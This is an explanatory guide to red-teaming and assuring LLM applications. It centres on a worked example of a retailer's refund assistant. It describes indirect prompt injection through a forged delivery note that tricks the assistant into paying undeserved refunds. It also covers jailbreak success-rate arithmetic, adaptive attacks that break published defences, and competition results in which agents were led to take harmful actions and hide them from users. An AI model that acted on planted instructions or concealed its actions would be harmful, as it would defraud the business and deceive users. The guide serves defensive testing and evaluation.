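The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to confirm that the search component retrieves the planted text before they test whether the model acts on it. Without this check, a tester who plants an instruction to issue a refund in a help page and sees no refund can't tell whether the model ignored the instruction or never received it because the search didn't find the page. The Exchange also advises testers to plant text in documents that should rank low, because search systems sometimes return unexpected passages.

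Many RAG failures have little to do with how the model behaves. For instance, the system may lose permissions when it copies documents into the index. Testers therefore need to understand search systems as well as attacks, and a firm that only sends prompts will miss these failures.

### The four layers of an agent

For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends penetration tests of four layers:

- **Model reasoning.** Testers try to change the agent's goal or mislead it about the facts. They run long conversations separately from single messages, because a rule that holds on the first turn may fail by the tenth.
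- **Tool execution.** Testers call tools without authorisation and tamper with the details of a call, such as the amount or the order number.
- **Infrastructure.** Testers look for exposed passwords and keys, and check whether an agent under attack can alter or suppress its own logs. If it can, the logs are poor evidence for every other test.
- **Messages between agents.** Testers forge or alter messages and impersonate one agent to another. The refund assistant works alone, so the report should mark this layer as not applicable. If the retailer later adds a warehouse agent that confirms returns, the layer will need testing.

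Staff who approve an agent's actions can also be targets. Refunds above $100 need a person's approval, so testers might check whether false urgency or a long run of routine requests leads staff to approve a refund they should reject.

Before attacking a control, testers should confirm that it works under normal conditions. If a $100 refund limit was never switched on, a $150 refund isn't evidence that an attack defeated it.

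Testers should also test access controls directly, without going through the model, because the model's refusals can hide a missing control. Suppose a refund tool doesn't check whether the item was returned, and the model wrongly requests a refund in 1 of every 100 attempts. A tester who makes 50 attempts through the chat has about a 60% chance of seeing no failure, while a single request sent directly to the tool would expose the missing check.

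If the retrieval component gives the model a staff-only passage and the model declines to repeat it, the customer sees nothing wrong. The OWASP AI Exchange still counts this as a failure, because the passage has already reached a model that should not have received it. Another customer may find a wording that gets the model to reveal it.

### People and automated tools

Automated tools make it practical to repeat tests, but they differ in how well they can imitate a particular attacker. CSET examined 23 red-teaming resources, 18 of which could run tests directly against a target. These ranged from ready-made benchmarks, such as NVIDIA's Garak, to frameworks, such as Inspect from the UK's AI Security Institute. The benchmarks are convenient to run, but they send a fixed set of prompts and so can't adapt a conversation to the refund assistant's answers. A framework can run a test that does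 this, but testers have to supply their own data and code.

Practitioners have been sceptical of automation. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The paper reports that 11 of 15 red teamers had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones. They complained of poor performance, inaccurate judgements and a bad fit with the work. Models have improved a great deal since those interviews, so the complaint about performance probably applies less now. The problem of fit is more lasting, because even a better model has to be given details of the system under test, such as the fact that this retailer's delivery notes are editable.

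One interviewee, who worked for an outsourced testing firm, said his team needed large amounts of convincing misinformation to test a system but could find little online. He had ChatGPT rewrite single items into many versions, and the whole team adopted the method. A tester of the refund assistant could divide the work in the same way, by thinking of the forged return record, having a model write 50 versions of it, and reading the logs of the versions that worked.

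### Judging and rating the results

The OWASP procedure pairs each attack with a detection method before the run. For example, if the attack asks for someone's phone number, the tester searches the reply for any series of digits. This is easy to run but imprecise, and at a shop it would also flag order numbers. When an attack tries to trigger an action, it is usually better to check what happened downstream than to scan the reply. For a refund attack, the tester checks whether the payment service recorded a refund.

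Some replies need a person or another model to judge them. Human review and LLM judges were the two most common methods in the Singapore pilot. One was used in 13 of the 17 cases and the other in 14, though AI Verify Foundation's text and table differ on which was which. Most testers who used LLM judges checked them extensively against human judgements. Testing software may not make such checks easy. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used AI scorers, none had explicit support for human scoring, and CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable the scores were.

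Under the OWASP procedure, an application fails the test if the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, so an attack can work technically without being serious. Testers should assume that attackers know the attack, which makes it likely wherever attackers can type directly into the system. The likelihood of an indirect injection depends on whether the attacker can get text into the data unnoticed. A fast and effective response to an alarm can make a risk acceptable, but a low success rate alone can't when the possible harm is severe.

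For agents, the OWASP AI Exchange adds four considerations: how much the agent can do without approval, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. A doctored delivery note raises concerns on three of these, because the assistant pays without approval, the note stays in the customer's record, and the retailer may struggle to recover the money.

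### One finding from start to finish

The following example uses invented figures. The threat model is a customer who wants refunds for goods they have kept. The evaluator has a copy of the refund assistant in its production configuration and access to its logs and refund tool.

The tester begins with an order for $80 shoes that the fictional customer has received, has not returned and has not reported as faulty. The tester asks for a refund in 50 separate conversations, using an ordinary delivery note, and never gets one. The tester also confirms that the assistant refunds 20 genuine returns. The tester needs these checks to tell whether the attack made any difference.

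The tester then replaces the note with text that imitates a warehouse entry confirming the return, and runs the same request 50 more times. The assistant promises a refund in 17 conversations, but the payment service records only 14 refunds, so the reproduction rate is 28% (14 of 50). The three promises that produced no refund belong in a separate finding, because customers might try to hold the shop to them. If attempts are independent, a customer who tried seven times would have about a 90% chance of at least one refund.

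To find the cause, the tester sends requests directly to the refund tool and finds that it checks only the amount. The tool correctly rejects a request for $101, but it pays $80 for the unreturned shoes and another $80 for the same order when the tester repeats the request.

This second payment affects the severity rating. In a simple scheme from AISI Japan's annex, the evaluator scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 and adds the two scores. Feasibility is 3 because the attack needs no technical knowledge. The annex's examples of impact are mostly outages, leaks and slow service, so the evaluator has to decide how to score theft. A single $80 loss would score 1, for a total of 4, which is a medium rating, and the fix could wait until the retailer next replaces the system. Repeated refunds on the same order deserve at least a 2, which brings the total to at least 5. That is a high rating,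 so the retailer should fix the current system.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Customers can get refunds for goods they have kept by forging a return record in the delivery note |
| Configuration | Copy of the production system; same model version, prompts, permissions and filters |
| Attacker | Any customer with an ordinary account |
| Steps | Place an order, edit the delivery note to imitate a warehouse entry, ask the assistant for a refund. Exact text supplied to the retailer separately |
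| Reproduction rate | 14 of 50 conversations led to a recorded refund, compared with 0 of 50 with an ordinary note |
| Cause | The model accepts the note as a company record, and the refund tool checks only the amount |
| Severity | High: feasibility 3, impact 2 |
| Recommended fix | Make the refund tool check the warehouse's own return record and any earlier refunds; send claims about faulty goods to staff |
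| Retest | No refunds in 100 conversations, half with the original note and half with new versions. The model requested a refund in 23 of them and the tool rejected all 23. Direct requests for unreturned or already refunded goods also failed. All 20 genuine returns still led to refunds |
| Not tested | Notes in languages other than English; text in photographs |

The retest shows that the model is still easy to fool, but the evaluator can close the finding because program code now blocks the payment. The direct requests are the best evidence that the block works, because a hundred conversations without a refund would, by themselves, be compatible with an attack success rate of up to about 3%. A drawback of the fix is that staff now have to handle every claim about faulty goods.

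The last row matters as much as the others. The OWASP AI Exchange treats gaps in coverage as findings, so that readers do not mistake an untested route for a safe one.

A retest covers the system as it was when tested. AISI Japan recommends testing again after changes such as a new system prompt, further training of the model or new security measures. Clients do not seem keen to pay for this follow-up. Pratt, in *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust*, a page from the non-profit Partnership on AI, reports that assurance firms do most of their work before deployment and that monitoring after deployment is the service clients request least.

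### What testers find hard

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot gives some idea of how outside testing works on real products. AI Verify Foundation accepted only applications that were live or being prepared for launch. Testing had to be technical and cover the application itself, not review a company's processes.

Many of the pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, though a few needed hundreds of hours. Deciding what to test took so much of this time that little remained for running tests. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, but two used tens of thousands or more.

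The most common difficulty was finding or creating suitable test data, which affected 13 of the 17 cases. Realistic examples, unusual cases and plausible attacks were all scarce. In five cases, testers had trouble with the speed or availability of the application's interface. In five, possibly including some of the same cases, they had trouble with confidentiality, privacy or security rules, which sometimes denied them access to the system prompt or even the application itself. Testers lacked detailed records of what happened inside the application in four cases, had trouble getting time with subject experts in four, and had trouble reproducing results in three.

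IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of what outside testing involves but doesn't show how many flaws it finds. Only three of the applications had security tests, so the figures describe LLM application testing in general better than they describe adversarial testing.

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teaming came only after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a late launch. One of the two interviewees from outsourced testing firms said that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that his team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. The other described a test of weather prediction software in which his team got into the back end and paused the sensors. The defenders had no way to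 fix the flaw, and furious leaders ordered the team to stop.

Other testers were given too narrow a task. One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. That kind of test would not reveal faults unrelated to wording, like a refund tool that issues the same refund twice.

Ren and colleagues' seventeen interviews can't show how common such pressure is, because they were all in one country and more than half were with people who had under a year's experience. The pilot's report doesn't mention such pressure, but that isn't strong evidence against it. The report names most of the companies involved, and a testing firm has little to gain from complaining about a client in public, whereas Ren and colleagues' interviewees were anonymous.

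One researcher said in the interviews that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for flaws along the same lines and become less creative, which is a reason to hire outsiders. AISI Japan also wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the system. It recommends analysing risks from an attacker's point of view as early as the planning phase. For the refund assistant, that would have meant asking who can write in the delivery note before anyone connected the assistant to a tool that pays out money.

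## How much do the numbers in a report show?

In the worked example, a forged delivery note led to undeserved refunds in 14 of 50 conversations. The evaluator could report an attack success rate (ASR) of 28%. It could also truthfully report 100%, because the testers had a single goal, a refund on one pair of shoes, and they reached it. A reader can't interpret either number without knowing what the testers counted.

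### What an attack success rate measures

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), all Microsoft employees, treats an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates the views of a whole population. Four choices define that probability, and a fifth, the judge, affects how accurately the test measures it.

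| Choice | What it settles | In the refund test |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | What would count as success if an expert could check every case perfectly | The shop pays for goods that the customer has kept and that have no fault |
| Distribution of goals | What attackers want, and how common each goal is | Refunds on orders of various kinds and prices |
| Conditions | What attackers know, what they can reach and how much effort they can spend | An ordinary account, an editable delivery note and no sight of the system prompt |
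| Aggregation rule | How the results of single attempts become one rate | Each conversation counts once |
| Judge | Who or what decides on success in practice | A check of the payment service's record against the order |

In symbols, let g be a goal picked at random from the distribution, and L(g) the application's response to an attack with that goal. Let s equal 1 if the response meets the success criteria and 0 if it doesn't. When each goal gets one attempt, the attack success probability is

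Pr[ s(L(g), g) = 1 ].

When each goal gets K attempts and one success is enough, it is

Pr[ s = 1 for at least one of the K responses ].

Testers have no perfect expert to supply s. They run n goals, let the judge J decide on each, and report the average:

ASR = (J₁ + J₂ + … + Jₙ) / n.

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a published "attack success rate" is usually the share of goals that testers reached, often after many attacks on each, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. They also found that the definition in papers is frequently ambiguous and that the released code frequently omits the calculation.

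Even with all five choices fixed, chance leaves a wide margin of error. If attacks succeed in 14 of 50 independent conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 17% to 42%. *Best Practice*, a guide for third-party evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends reporting such intervals and stating the aggregation rule. However, the guide mainly covers tests of what models can do and leaves out red teaming and the interpretation of results, so it is only partly useful to someone reading an ASR.

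### Comparing two rates

A retailer usually wants an attack success rate in order to learn whether a fix worked or which of two models is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates supports such a conclusion if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each test accurately measures the probability it is supposed to measure.

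They illustrate the first condition with a medical example. If 65% of patients on a new drug survived for two years and 40% of patients on the old drug survived for three, those figures wouldn't show that the new drug is better. Studying more patients wouldn't help, because the two figures measure survival over different periods.

Mismatches like this are easy to miss in security testing. In a 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, the new method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the established method generated one response for the final count. A request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

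Huang and colleagues credited their success to varying the model's decoding settings, which control how randomly it picks its words. To check this, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 responses to each of the original 100 requests under each of 49 settings, using two Llama 2 chat models. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the chance that at least one of the 49 responses succeeded rose as the settings became more random. The added randomness made many requests less likely to work, but it gave others a slight chance where they had practically none, and a request with a slight chance on each try can be likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

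They then sent 160 plain requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its outputs highly random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. An earlier study of 17 jailbreaks had reported 88% for the best one against the same model, and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the success credited to sophisticated jailbreaks came from repeated attempts. Llama 2 is an old model, but the same arithmetic applies to any system whose outputs vary.

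For the refund assistant, suppose that a doctored delivery note works in 1% of conversations. A fraudster who tries 100 times, each attempt independent of the others, gets at least one refund with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Two evaluators could correctly report 1% and 63% for the same assistant. The second figure is closer to what the retailer needs to know if customers can keep trying. If the retailer limited each account to five refund requests a month, the figure would fall to about 5% per account each month, but a fraudster could make more attempts by opening more accounts.

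Repeated attempts may not be independent. A rate of 1% could mean that every note works once in 100 tries, or that one note in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, a fraudster who picks a note at random and keeps reusing it has only a 1% chance of ever succeeding, while one who writes 100 different notes still has a 63% chance of at least one success. An evaluator can show which case applies by reporting results for each note separately.

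Test results that Anthropic published in February 2026 in the system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, as reported by VentureBeat, show this kind of variation. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If every attempt had had the same independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 99% within 25 attempts, so some test cases must have been much harder to break than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, it was zero even without safeguards. A retailer that read only the coding result would learn little about the security of an assistant that clicks through web pages.

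Other differences can make comparisons misleading. Some testers write a new attack for each goal, while others must use one attack for every goal. Some report results on the same goals they used to develop their attacks, which inflates the success rate. Comparisons between kinds of risk are especially weak. If a report gives attack success rates of 40% for data leaks and 10% for undeserved refunds, the assistant may be worse at protecting data, or the testers may have chosen easier targets for the leaks.

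### Bad test cases and mistaken judges

Two rates with the same definition can still mislead if the tests don't measure what they are meant to, and one cause is poorly chosen test cases. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests from the jailbreak study, which were meant to violate model providers' policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two no violation. A model that answers such requests gets a high ASR without doing anything wrong. The refund assistant's ASR would be too high for the same reason if testers counted every mention of the $100 limit as a leak when the shop already publishes that limit in its help pages.

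The other cause is the judge. If the judge catches a share c of real successes and wrongly flags a share f of failures, and the true rate is t, the expected result is

reported rate = c × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose that 2% of attacks on the refund assistant work, and that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 conversations, 20 attacks succeed and the judge catches 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The evaluator therefore reports 67 successes, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes.

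Worse, the error hides improvement. If the retailer fixed the flaw completely, the rate measured with the same judge would still be 5%, and a reader who saw it fall from 6.7% to 5% would conclude that the fix had barely helped.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true success rate by reversing the formula: (6.7 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5) = 2%. But when successes are rare, a small error in the false alarm rate changes the result a lot. With a rate of 6% instead of 5%, the same calculation gives 0.8%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 failed attacks checked by a person. For a single test, it takes less work to have someone read the 67 flagged conversations, discard the 49 false alarms, and then read a sample of the unflagged conversations for successes the judge missed.

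False alarms also become more likely with repetition. If an assistant never pays an undeserved refund, a judge with a 5% false alarm rate would still report at least one successful attack in 20 attempts about 64% of the time, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent.

Using the same judge for two products doesn't make the results comparable, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%.

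*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges from the research literature with 6,642 human labels of responses from four openly available models under five kinds of attack. In a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. That attack generated a great many responses, which gave the judge many chances to mark a harmless one as harmful.

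The "coin flip" overstates the problem for a whole test run. The researchers paid for human labels only on responses that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the sample left out most plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The four judges are also older, specialised models, and a current general model with detailed instructions may do better. It is harder to dismiss the finding that on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong. A vendor's assurance that three models agreed on each verdict is therefore weak evidence. The researchers found that collecting several flagged responses for each request, instead of stopping at the first, made evaluations more reliable.

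Judge errors matter less for refund fraud, which evaluators can check against the payment record, than for findings about what the assistant writes, such as insults or invented return policies.

### What a pass shows

The retest in the worked example ended with no refunds in 100 conversations, which a report could give as "attack success rate: 0%". On that evidence alone, the highest true rate still possible at 95% confidence comes from solving

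(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, 100 independent trials would come up empty less than 5% of the time. A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials. For example, bringing the limit down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a success. If fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a month, a rate of 3% would mean 30 refunds, or up to $3,000.

Even 3% may be too optimistic. If the evaluator had written ten different notes and run each ten times, the 100 trials would test only ten notes. If all ten notes failed, up to about 26% of such notes could still work.

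The calculation also assumes that real attackers choose their attacks the way the testers do, which they don't. Static testing uses a fixed list of known attacks, but fraudsters read the assistant's reply, change the note and try again. Adaptive testing imitates this, and its results can be very different from those of static testing.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The creators of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with methods adapted to its design, using automated search, human testers or both, with plenty of computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time. The team checked the successful attacks by hand to rule out judge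 errors.

A static test can miss weaknesses that an adaptive attack finds. In one set of results, researchers ran a standard fixed attack against GPT-5 Mini, first with no added defence and then with each of seven defences. The attack had a 0% success rate in all eight cases. An adaptive search then succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, and in between 47% and 81% with one, depending on the defence. A buyer who relied on the fixed attack would have seen no difference between a protected model and an unprotected one.

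Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the people had hundreds of chances between them and the search had one run per scenario. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

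The results of the same competition again depend heavily on the aggregation rule. Participants produced 69 successful attacks on one of the defences, although only between 0% and 2.4% of submissions against it succeeded, depending on the model. In another challenge, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash had a success rate of 29% without a defence and 44% with one. The defence may have made the model easier to attack, or the attackers may have put more skill or effort into the defended version.

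Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much breaking it would cost, so they assumed that attackers know how the defence works and can spend heavily. They also left out defences in which the agent plans its steps before it reads any untrusted text, since attacks on these were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks. The study is therefore strong evidence against defences that rely on a model to resist or detect an attack, but it provides much less evidence about ordinary code, such as a refund tool that checks the warehouse's records before it pays.

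According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can't prove that a defence is robust, only fail to prove that it is broken. That failure is stronger evidence of robustness if the testers tried harder, so a report of a pass needs to include the number of attempts, the time spent, what the testers knew and whether they adapted their attacks.

### Results from 2026

Newer models are harder to attack, but determined attackers still succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. Large AI developers and government institutes supported the competition, and some of their staff are co-authors of the paper. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from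 the user. Every model failed at least once, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Those rates look low partly because the organisers counted every attempt, although participants could try out attacks freely and submit only the ones they wanted judged. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The ranking also calls for some caution, because participants chose which anonymous model to attack and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results.

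The pace of successful attacks is more worrying than the averages. For each model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in line with the number of attempts until the end. That growth would have slowed if attackers had been running out of weaknesses. However, Dziemian and colleagues gave participants more information than most real attackers have, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. They describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

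Developers have since replaced many of those models. In *AUTOPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Haiku 5.5, with an automated attacker that adapts to each scenario. Haiku 5.5 was the most robust model they tested, yet their attacker's success rate against it was 20% to 50% higher than those of other recent adaptive attackers. So even in adaptive tests, the success rate depends on which attacker the evaluator uses. Damianakis and Psounis also gave their attacker generous conditions, and they say their figures don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

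They mainly argue that an attack success rate (ASR) measures how often a system breaks but not how many different ways it can be broken. In another study they cite, a search that kept exploiting what already worked succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that explored more widely succeeded 40% of the time and found 81. The second search would be far more useful to the retailer, because each distinct vulnerability may need its own fix. Five refunds obtained through five different routes probably involve five problems, compared with one problem for twenty refunds obtained through a single forged return record.

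Broad attackers can also miss a weakness that a specialist would find. Damianakis and Psounis cite results for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios but an attacker limited to one family of techniques in only 36%. An evaluator that reports a single overall rate should also list the kinds of attack the testers tried and which ones worked.

### Why results expire

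Several kinds of change can make a test result out of date.

| What changes | Example | Why the old result may no longer hold |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The developer replaces it, or runs it differently under the same name | The refusals that testers saw came from the old version |
| The system prompt | The retailer adds "be generous to loyal customers" | Attackers have a new argument for a refund |
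| The tools | The assistant can now change delivery addresses | An injection that used to produce a bad reply can now redirect a parcel |
| The data | The search component starts to read customer reviews | Anyone who writes a review can plant an instruction |
| The attacks | Someone publishes a new method | Attackers can do more, although the product is the same |

The retailer may not know that the model has changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities when run by different providers, and that changes a provider makes can alter the model's behaviour in ways that overall scores don't reveal. It tells evaluators to record the model version, the provider and all relevant settings. Without that record, nobody can tell later whether a result still applies.

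A new model can do better than earlier ones on one test and worse on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports the company's best result so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. It also reports that the model gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Adding the safety instructions from Anthropic's own chat service to the system prompt improved the results, but a retailer that wrote its own prompt wouldn't automatically get that improvement.

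People can also disagree about whether a new version is weaker. When Anthropic released the previous generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its system card described their resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of earlier models, and reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an outside review of the same document, concluded that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic had given this little prominence beneath a reassuring headline. Both could be right if the model improved on one benchmark and got worse in other tests. It would be safer for the retailer to rerun its own tests before switching.

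Saved attacks make such reruns easy, but they become less useful over time. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a company that unknowingly trains its next system on the material in a benchmark. The score then improves, although the system may be no better at anything outside the benchmark. Damianakis and Psounis similarly argue that as models get harder to attack, a static test increasingly measures how outdated its attacks are. Gray Swan responds by repeating its competition with new scenarios and models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

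A retailer can't hold a competition every few months, but it can rerun old attacks after each change. It can pay for new adaptive tests less often, or whenever it adds a tool or data source.

Some results last longer than others. If the refund tool's own code rejects payments for unreturned goods, that result doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds after a model upgrade. It expires when someone changes the tool or the warehouse records it relies on. Evaluators can help by stating which part of the system each result depends on.

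### Is red teaming security theatre?

Some critics suspect that red teaming is partly for show. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) make the best-known version of this criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*. They examined the research literature and six exercises, mostly by large AI developers, and found no agreement on what red teaming covers, how to do it or what to report. Organisers often gave testers vague aims such as finding "harmful" behaviour. Testers with little time sometimes focused on whatever was easiest to trigger and left more complex risks untested. Organisers published specific examples of what they had found in only three of the six cases.

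Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much. They accept that companies may be using it effectively in private, and they offer a list of questions to make it more rigorous. The first question is which version of the system the testers will examine, and a later one is whether the testers' resources realistically match an attacker's.

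Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, add that red teaming becomes "performative" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. They also criticize testers for concentrating on models and neglecting the systems around them. One of the three works for Vijil, which sells testing, so his employer would benefit from the broader and continuing work they call for, though their point about follow-up would be hard to dispute.

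The six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined took place in 2023 or earlier and tested general models, so their findings apply only loosely to a well-scoped test of one application. The refund test, for example, has a named attacker, a definite harm and a payment record that shows whether the attack worked. Their criticism applies better to a report that says only that experts "red teamed" a product and found it safe.

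A test can also be useful without better statistics. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are sceptical of success rates, exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure is possible. Finding one serious flaw can be worth the cost of a test, even if nobody can say how often it would occur. Once the testers have shown that a forged note earns a refund, the retailer has to fix the refund tool whether the note works 28% of the time or 2%, since a fraudster can keep trying. A flawed judge does little harm here either, because someone can check the one payment by hand.

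That reply applies only to reports that contain findings. When a report has none, the retailer has no example to check and no flaw to fix, and is paying for reassurance. This is when it is most reasonable to suspect security theatre, and a rate of 0% does not remove that suspicion. The retailer would at least be able to judge how far to trust the result if the report recorded what the testers tried, how they changed their attacks after each failure and where they ran out of time.

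## What does a governance review check that attacks cannot?

Testers can confirm that the refund tool rejects a request for $101, but their attacks can't show who chose the $100 limit, whether somebody raised it during last month's sale, or how many employees could remove it tomorrow. A governance review looks for answers like these in a company's policies, records, responsibilities and controls. A control is anything meant to prevent or catch a failure, such as program code, a rule that two people must approve each change, or a weekly check of the logs.

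### What reviewers look at

Reviewers usually start with an inventory that lists the company's AI systems and a named owner for each. An attack test covers only the systems the client puts in scope, so it would miss a chatbot that the marketing team launched and forgot about.

Reviewers then read the risk assessment, which deals mainly with what could go wrong for the company, and the impact assessment, which deals with harm to other people. For the refund assistant, the risk assessment should cover fraud, and the impact assessment should cover honest customers who can't get their money back. *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement*, from ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems, also defines a data flow diagram, which shows all the data that enters and leaves a system. The retailer's diagram would show text going from a box that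 customers can edit to the model that decides on refunds, and a reviewer could ask what checks the text before it reaches the model.

Reviewers check who approved each tool and whether anyone compared what it can do with what the assistant needs. They also ask how long the retailer keeps conversations and who can read them. The retailer rents its model, so its contract with the developer should specify whether the developer can train on customers' messages and how much notice it must give before changing or withdrawing the model.

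Change control covers who may alter the system prompt, the tools or the model version, and which tests they must rerun first. In case something still goes wrong, reviewers also check that somebody reads the logs, that someone on duty at the weekend has the authority to switch off the refund tool, and that the staff who approve refunds above $100 sometimes refuse one. ForHumanity adds a confidential channel for customers and the public to report harm. Without one, the retailer might never hear about the genuine returns that its assistant turned down.

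### How reviewers gather evidence

Reviewers can ask people questions (which auditors call inquiry), inspect documents and settings (inspection), watch staff at work (observation), or carry out a control again themselves (re-performance). Inquiry is the weakest of these. If a manager says that staff check every large refund, the reviewer can also inspect the approvals, watch the person handling the queue, or decide an old case again. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a guide by the accounting firm KPMG to judging reports on suppliers' controls, tells readers to challenge a report whose tests consist mostly of inquiry.

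The evidence also has to match the conclusion. A control is well designed if it would deal with the risk when it works as intended. It operated effectively if it worked that way throughout a period. A written rule and one example may be enough to judge the design, but KPMG warns against the "test of one" fallacy, in which an auditor treats a single example as evidence about the whole period. For instance, one security alert shows that a monitoring tool is in use, but not that staff dealt with alerts consistently all year.

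Current settings can be misleading in the same way. Suppose the retailer raised its refund limit from $100 to $500 for a four-day sale in November and then restored it. A reviewer who inspected the setting in December would see $100, and an attack tester would find that the tool rejected a $101 refund. Someone would have to read the change history to discover the temporary increase. The payment records would then show how much the higher limit cost.

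Reviewers often examine a sample of records instead of all of them. If the shop paid 600 refunds above $100 in a year and a reviewer found staff approval for each of 25 picked at random, as many as 66 of the 600 could still lack approval, at 95% confidence. The reviewer has little need to sample here, because a simple database query can match every refund to an approval. Sampling is more useful for judging whether the approvals were sensible, since a person has to read those cases.

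### The records behind the $100 limit

A reviewer who wanted to examine the refund limit might ask the retailer for nine records.

| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry for the assistant | The retailer knows that the assistant pays refunds, and has made someone responsible for it | Whether that person does the job |
| Risk and impact assessments | Someone considered fraud and wrongly refused customers, and gave a reason for choosing $100 | Whether they overlooked a risk |
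| Signed approval of the limit | A manager with the authority to accept the losses agreed to $100 | Whether developers put the limit into the code |
| The refund tool's current code and settings | The tool is set to reject sums above $100 today | What the limit was last month |
| Change history | Who changed the limit, when, and who approved the change | Whether anyone could get round the change process |
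| List of who can alter the limit | Which employees and programs have that power, and that the assistant is not among them | Whether anyone has misused it |
| All refund payments, matched to staff approvals | No refund above $100 went out without approval | Whether customers deserved the smaller refunds |
| Staff decisions on larger refunds, with times and reasons | Staff read the cases and refuse some | Whether they notice a skilful fraud |
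| Incident plan and notes from a rehearsal | Staff have practised switching off the refund tool, and how long it took | Whether they would notice that they needed to |

The payment records are probably the best evidence, because the retailer needs them for its own accounts and didn't create them for the reviewer. Dates matter too, because a week-old risk assessment for an assistant that has been live for a year mainly shows that the retailer knew a review was coming.

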